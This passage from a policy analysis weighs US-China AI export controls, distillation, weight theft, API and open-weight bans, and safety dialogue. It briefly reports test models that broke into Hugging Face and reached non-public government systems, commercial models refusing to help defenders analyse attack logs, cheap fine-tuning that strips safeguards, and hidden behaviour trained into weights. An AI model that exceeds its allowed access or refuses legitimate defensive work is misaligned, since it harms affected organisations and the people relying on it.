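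Washington has done little about distillation beyond accusing the companies. The House committee wants Congress to define unauthorized distillation as a controlled transfer of technology and to have officials consider prosecuting it as economic espionage. By June 2026 a committee of US government departments had judged DeepSeek a security risk, but the Commerce Department held off blacklisting it to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Freifeld. In July American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

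The State Department did sanction five Chinese companies and funds in October, but over documents that an engineer had taken from Google.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were unnamed, and each side has a reason to prefer its own explanation. If distillation explains the progress, American officials can say the chip controls are working and need only better enforcement, whereas progress that came mostly from other factors would make the controls look weaker and the Chinese companies more original.

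The gap is fairly small on general tasks. DeepSeek wrote in its V4 technical report that the model was about three to six months behind the leaders, according to Lawfare. The German broadcaster DW reports that Kimi K3 matched or beat Claude Fable 5 in some tests. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98 per cent of customers the remaining difference did not justify paying 10 to 20 times more.

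The gap was wider in hacking. In the July assessment by the British and American testers, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting browser flaws. That was above the previous best open-weight model's 24 per cent but well below the scores of the best closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the overall score is imprecise because it rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks. Developers in both countries have since released new models.

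Distillation would produce roughly this pattern of a narrow general gap and a wide gap in hacking, because American models answer ordinary questions freely but refuse many requests for help with attacks. However, a small general weakness could also produce a wide gap in the network test. If the 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model that got each one right 93 per cent of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, while a model that got each one right 98.7 per cent of the time would finish about two in three. Those rates are close to the results for Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models, so this test can't show whether distillation is responsible.

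The US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, because Anthropic had shut it off for most of June. That is too little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, so Moonshot must already have had a very good model, and Fable 5's answers can only have improved the last stage of its training. Earlier Claude and GPT models, which the agencies say Moonshot had used since at least mid-2025, could have contributed more.

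Distillation probably helps Chinese developers follow American ones more closely, but there is no good public estimate of how many months it saves. The best evidence would come from training the same Chinese base model with and without answers from American models. DeepSeek made this kind of comparison using answers from its own model, R1. The companies could run the experiment with American answers but have little reason to publish the results.

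### Stealing the weights

People often describe distillation as theft, so it is easily confused with stealing the model itself. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported on an April memo about distillation, written by President Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, as if foreigners were breaking into American networks to extract the models. Estimates of how much Western technology leaked to the Soviet Union had a similar problem because they counted spying and open-market purchases together.

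Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model. Kimi K3's weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection could transfer in just over six hours. The leading closed models may be about the same size, though their developers don't publish their sizes. A developer that monitors the data leaving its computers should be able to notice a transfer that large. The most likely thieves are employees with access and the intelligence services of major states, which could combine hacking with recruiting an insider. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, and thought that protecting the weights against the most capable states would take much more investment.

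No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have been publicly confirmed. The best-known leak involved Meta's first Llama model in 2023. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

The Google case behind the October sanctions involved know-how. From May 2022 to April 2023 Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material described Google's AI supercomputing systems. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in Shanghai and told investors it could build a similar system. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage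 charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The sanctions bar Americans from investing in Ding's company, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had given the company seed money, and three related entities. This may hurt MiraclePlus, which invests in many Chinese start-ups, but does not recover the documents. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets.

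Stolen weights would be much more useful than distilled answers in the short run. The thief would have all the model's abilities, including hacking skills that the developer's safeguards keep from customers, and could train the refusals away. The thief could also distill the model without a developer watching for suspicious accounts, and could see reasoning that customers don't see. But the weights do not include the training data or the methods that would help someone build the next version. Documents like the ones Ding took might be more helpful for that, if the recipient had the chips and engineers to use them.

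### Faster than copying a computer

The Soviet Union delivered its first copy of IBM's System/360 seven years after the original. By contrast, when Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can start training as soon as it has enough answers, without having to buy a machine through a middleman, take it apart or build a factory.

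The teacher model's answers do not show how it was made, just as a finished chip does not show the temperature and timing of each production step. The missing information was a severe problem for Soviet factories, which lacked a good process of their own and often could not make use of what they took. It matters less to Alibaba or Moonshot, which already know how to train large models and only need examples of what a better one does.

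Copying can still make a company dependent on the one it copies. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a related argument from Kratsios' memo, that companies that build on distillation may fall behind as American developers get better at blocking it. Soviet planners were tied to IBM's designs because thousands of organisations had written programs for those machines. A Chinese developer, by contrast, can start distilling from a different model whenever a better one appears, and if it loses access to all of them, its own model keeps the abilities it has already gained.

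## How tighter restrictions on both sides would probably play out

A government that withholds AI from a rival usually wants to lengthen its own lead. The restriction slows the rival, but it can also slow the exporting country's own developers, who lose revenue, users who would have reported faults, and research that foreigners would have shared. The net gain is the difference:

net gain in lead time = delay imposed on the rival − delay to the exporter's own developers

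These two examples cover two years, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the rival's pace of progress | 20% for 24 months | 20% for 6 months |
| Delay imposed on the rival | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |
| Cut in the exporter's own pace | 2.5% for 24 months | 7.5% for 24 months |
| Exporter's own delay | 0.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Net gain | 4.2 months | −0.6 months |

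The restriction harms the rival equally at first in both examples. But in example B, the rival finds a substitute after six months, and the exporter also loses customers in third countries who fear being cut off next. Those customers stay away even after the rival has recovered, so the exporter's lead ends up shorter than it would have been without the restriction.

Each government's supporters expect the outcome that suits them. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, as in example B. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China's effort to build its own AI chips was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both views could be right, because a country can develop its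 chip industry faster and still need years to catch up. In that case, the net gain would be positive at first but shrink later.

Losing staff can also slow the exporter. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Export controls can't explain much of that fall, but orders like the one in June 2026, which locked foreign employees out of their own company's models, could make it worse.

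### Whom withholding delays

Governments also withhold AI models to keep them from criminals and foreign hackers. When they do, it matters whether the people who defend computer networks lose access too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A developer that has already trained a dual-use AI model can keep the weights on its own servers, give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later, publish them at once with safeguards, or publish them with almost no restrictions.

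Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can try to get a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a model or using a foreign one. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, look for substitutes too. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders each have, at any moment, a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute. If they find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, they wait 1/λ years on average, and their chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

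In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders about 1.43. After a year of withholding, 61 per cent is the chance that adversaries have a substitute, compared with 50 per cent for defenders. Publishing the weights at the start would have given both groups the model for certain, raising their chances of access by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

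The main result is that withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster. In the baseline this advantage is about two months, after discounting later years. This does not mean the developer should publish. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so they gain almost the full benefit of publication, and nobody can recall the weights if the harm proves serious. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. If the rate of finding substitutes is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after one year. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster, publication can help them more than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

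Early access for selected defenders, an apparent compromise, works only if they install protection before adversaries find a substitute. In the baseline case, defenders take about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. If defenders take two years and adversaries need only three months, early access succeeds 11 per cent of the time.

Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and almost unrestricted publication in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Wider ranges raised the share for permanent control to 32 per cent, and narrower ones cut it to 8 per cent. Nobody has measured how fast real adversaries or defenders find substitutes, so officials can't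 use the model to choose a policy, but they can use it to identify what they would need to find out.

Commey describes one case in which restrictions hindered a defender. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Models behind commercial APIs refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. This is only one incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they take to resolve.

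The Chinese government already has good domestic models for everyday hacking tasks, so withholding American ones probably delays smaller countries' defenders more than Chinese state hackers. But in July, Kimi K3 could not fully exploit any of the browser flaws in the British and American test, so withholding the models that could do so may still have delayed even a major state on the hardest tasks.

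### Washington closes its APIs to Chinese users

OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve China, so a legal ban on API access to the best American models would change little at first. Microsoft would have to stop selling OpenAI's best models to businesses in China, and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries would lose any providers they still had. Enforcement would be the larger change, because American companies would have to check who owns every business account and perhaps ask individuals for identity documents.

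Chinese developers would probably respond by using more false accounts and resellers. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the three distillation campaigns it reported in February. If stricter checks made each false account cost $100 to set up (an invented figure), replacing them all would cost $2.4 million, which a large technology company could easily afford. The checks would hinder distillation more if they delayed the opening of new accounts, since a distiller wants answers from the newest model soon after its release.

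Tighter restrictions would mostly inconvenience honest customers in other countries. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards informal channels, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules. Gomes offers suggestive evidence, citing a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but not how many others obey them.

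American companies would also see less of what Chinese users do. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the centre of a network can either cut off a rival or watch that rival's traffic. Anthropic discovered the 2025 hacking campaign because the attackers were using its model. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no American company would have been able to notice.

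If the ban covered only Chinese users, allies would have less reason to leave American providers than they had in June. They would still see that Washington was building the means to exclude other nationalities. The US government also worries about cutoffs. Commey notes that a June 2026 memorandum told American agencies to prevent vendors from disabling systems the agencies need for national security. Other governments will probably want the same protection.

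Beijing could stop Chinese companies from selling API access to Americans, but this would do little harm as long as Americans could run the same models from their published weights. New mineral restrictions would hurt more and would fit Beijing's past behaviour. An early sign of a US API ban would be a Senate vote on the Remote Access Security Act, or a Commerce Department rule requiring AI companies to verify who owns their customers. If the ban exempted allies, the United States would probably gain slightly on balance, since American companies have few Chinese sales left to lose.

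### Beijing keeps its best weights at home

If China stopped releasing its best weights, existing copies would keep working, but their users would gradually fall behind. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and nobody replaced them, that lag would grow by about a month every month, reaching 16 to 19 months after a year.

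Other developers would probably fill part of the gap. OpenAI published open weights in 2025, and US policy supports American open-weight models. The October draft would also let foreigners use the newest Chinese models through an API, and some would presumably distill them. Chinese developers would then face the same distillation problem that American developers complain about now.

Companies that host Chinese models would be hurt first. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so many of its users must rent access. Poor countries would suffer later if Beijing also held back smaller models. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. People elsewhere depend on models small enough for ordinary servers. Beijing would have little reason to withhold the smaller models, since they pose less danger and win it goodwill. It could also give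 friendly governments private copies of the larger ones. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July.

This restriction would hurt China considerably. Its developers would lose outside improvements to their models and would have to serve more foreign customers on their own scarce chips. The leading American laboratories would hardly slow down, because they already have stronger models. China would therefore probably lose lead time overall, and Beijing would be more likely to impose the restriction for security reasons than to gain lead time. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that an attack on Chinese interests by someone using a Chinese model could plausibly trigger it.

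Washington would not need to retaliate, because it could encourage American companies to publish better model weights and try to win over the users China had abandoned. Governments aligned with neither country would probably keep copies of the last Chinese releases while they looked for a new supplier.

The clearest early sign that officials had begun to hold models back would be a longer wait between a model's launch and the publication of its weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model, and Moonshot waited 11 days after announcing Kimi K3 to publish its weights. A wait of several months would be such a sign, as would a long delay in issuing one of the "automatic" licences in the October draft.

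### Washington bans Chinese weights

The October order covers only civilian agencies of the US government. If Washington banned all Americans from hosting or using Chinese model weights, large cloud companies would remove Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek within weeks. Start-ups that had built products on those models would have to switch to others.

Commey reports prices from the British institute that give a rough idea of the cost. A long simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens would have cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that replaced DeepSeek with Opus would have paid about 70 times as much for the same amount of text. That is close to a worst case, because many companies could use a cheaper American model, and a stronger model may need fewer attempts to finish a task.

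The easiest way around the ban would be to disguise the weights. A company could train a Chinese model a little further, give it a new name and say nothing about where it came from. With more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen in circulation, inspectors would struggle to prove the origin of each one. Other users would keep copies on their own machines or rent a model hosted abroad.

The ban would hurt American start-ups, universities and security teams, while American developers of closed models would gain customers. Commey points out that a company profits from restricted access whether or not the restriction improves security, so officials should be careful about treating those developers' support as evidence of a danger. The security argument for a narrower ban is reasonable. Someone could train hidden behaviour into a model, and testers might miss it, so governments have good reason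 to keep foreign weights out of weapons and power grids even without a known flaw.

A general ban would hardly delay Chinese developers, who earn little from weights that people download for free. They would lose some feedback from American programmers, but the United States would lose cheap models and much of the research that depends on them. Of the two American bans, this one seems more likely to be a net loss.

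Most other countries would probably keep using Chinese weights unless Washington made them choose, for example by attaching conditions to chip sales. Beijing could do little to respond in kind, since it already keeps American closed models away from the Chinese public. It might instead exclude more American firms from government contracts, or let Chinese developers publish weights under licences that forbid American use. Extending the October order to federal contractors would be an early sign of a wider ban, because many of them would drop Chinese models from all their work instead of keeping two systems.

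### The two governments trade restrictions away

US-China talks on tariffs and minerals included a dialogue on AI for the first time in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Discussing these issues together makes it easier to trade an AI restriction for a concession on something else.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to maintain the trade truce but made no breakthrough on chips or rare earths, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In a plausible bargain, Washington would postpone its rule on rented computing, and Beijing would continue to approve mineral exports and promise to keep licensing open weights.

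Chinese developers would then be able to rent more chips from data centres in Southeast Asia, whose owners would also benefit. Chinese chip designers might lose customers, though Beijing could still tell companies not to buy American hardware. The Dutch and Japanese governments, which adopted chip-making controls partly at Washington's request, would learn that Washington may trade such controls for concessions that do not benefit them, so they would have less reason to accept its next request.

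Restrictions on models are harder to bargain over than restrictions on chips or minerals. If Washington allowed API sales to China, Chinese regulators could still keep the models from the public. If Beijing promised to stop distillation, American companies would have trouble telling whether traffic from false accounts had stopped or was better hidden. Either government could also keep its promise but impose a new restriction that the agreement did not cover, as Beijing did in June and August.

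Members of Congress who opposed a deal would probably try to write the controls into law, as Congress did with satellites, so that a president could not bargain them away. An early sign of a deal would be an extension of the mid-February deadline for data centres that serve Chinese companies. A partial deal of this kind seems the most likely of the four outcomes, because the two governments have already made one. A much broader deal seems unlikely while Washington bars China from buying any chip better than the H200.

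### What happens to work on safety

Outsiders can study open weights without the developer's permission. They can repeat tests, look inside the model and find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Some of this is possible with closed models too. Researchers cited by Gomes removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model for less than 20 cents by training it on ten harmful examples, but they relied on a training service that OpenAI offered to customers. The British and American governments didn't need public weights to test Kimi K3, since they published their assessment four days before the weights came out, but independent researchers rarely get such access.

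If Beijing withheld its best weights and Washington closed its APIs, each country's testers would know less about the other's models and depend more on what the two governments told each other. The arrangements for sharing that information are limited so far. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both and said the next round of the dialogue would be in November. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count.

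EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had yet said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release. Two days later the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, though Trump said they had not discussed what that meant. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said they had also agreed that people must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a separate November round or of anyone using the channel.

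An AI incident could easily test relations between the US and China. OpenAI's models have already reached other organisations' systems during tests, including non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June 2026. If an American model reached a Chinese power company's systems in the same way, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that officials could mistake a technical event for an attack because the two governments have no shared rules for giving notice or responding.

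Mistrust limits what the talks can do. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan said that cooperation might start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Choosing the right people would also help. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see a more self-interested reason to continue safety talks, namely that they give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That insight would become more valuable if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, though Chinese officials who know Washington is seeking it may say less.

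New restrictions have not ended the dialogue so far. Washington announced the rule on rented computing three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents still discussed AI safety. But because the current dialogue began as part of trade negotiations, either government could suspend it to gain an advantage on tariffs or minerals.

### If AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months would rarely have mattered much in 1980, when armies took years to put new technology into service. It could matter far more if AI does most of the work of improving AI. Suppose American developers reach a point where AI makes their progress five times as fast, and Chinese developers reach the same point six months later. In those six months, the Americans would make as much progress as they used to make in 30. The Chinese developers would still be six months behind by the calendar, but the gap in ability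 would have grown from six months of progress at the old pace to 30.

This is the best argument for giving up a lot to delay a rival. During those months the leader might find weaknesses in the rival's networks faster than the rival could repair them. It could also use part of its lead to test its models, which a developer with a competitor close behind may feel unable to do. Bessent makes a simpler version of the argument when he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

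However, faster research would also make the exporter's own delays more damaging. At five times the pace, the net gain in example A would equal 21 months of ordinary progress, and the net loss in example B would equal three months. Faster research would therefore increase a restriction's net effect, but it could not make a harmful restriction useful.

The argument also implies that some restrictions would be more useful than others. A developer whose AI does the research needs chips to run many copies of it, so chip controls would limit the rival's research directly. An API ban would matter less, because a developer might keep its best research model for itself anyway. Theft of that model's weights would be a disaster for the leader, but preventing it depends mostly on the developer's own security, because theft bypasses export licensing.

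Timing also matters because the restriction must still work when research speeds up. If that happens in 2027, Chinese developers will have had little time to replace American chips, and controls imposed now could leave them short of chips when they need them most. If it happens in the mid-2030s, the same controls may by then have led China to build a chip industry that Washington can no longer restrict.
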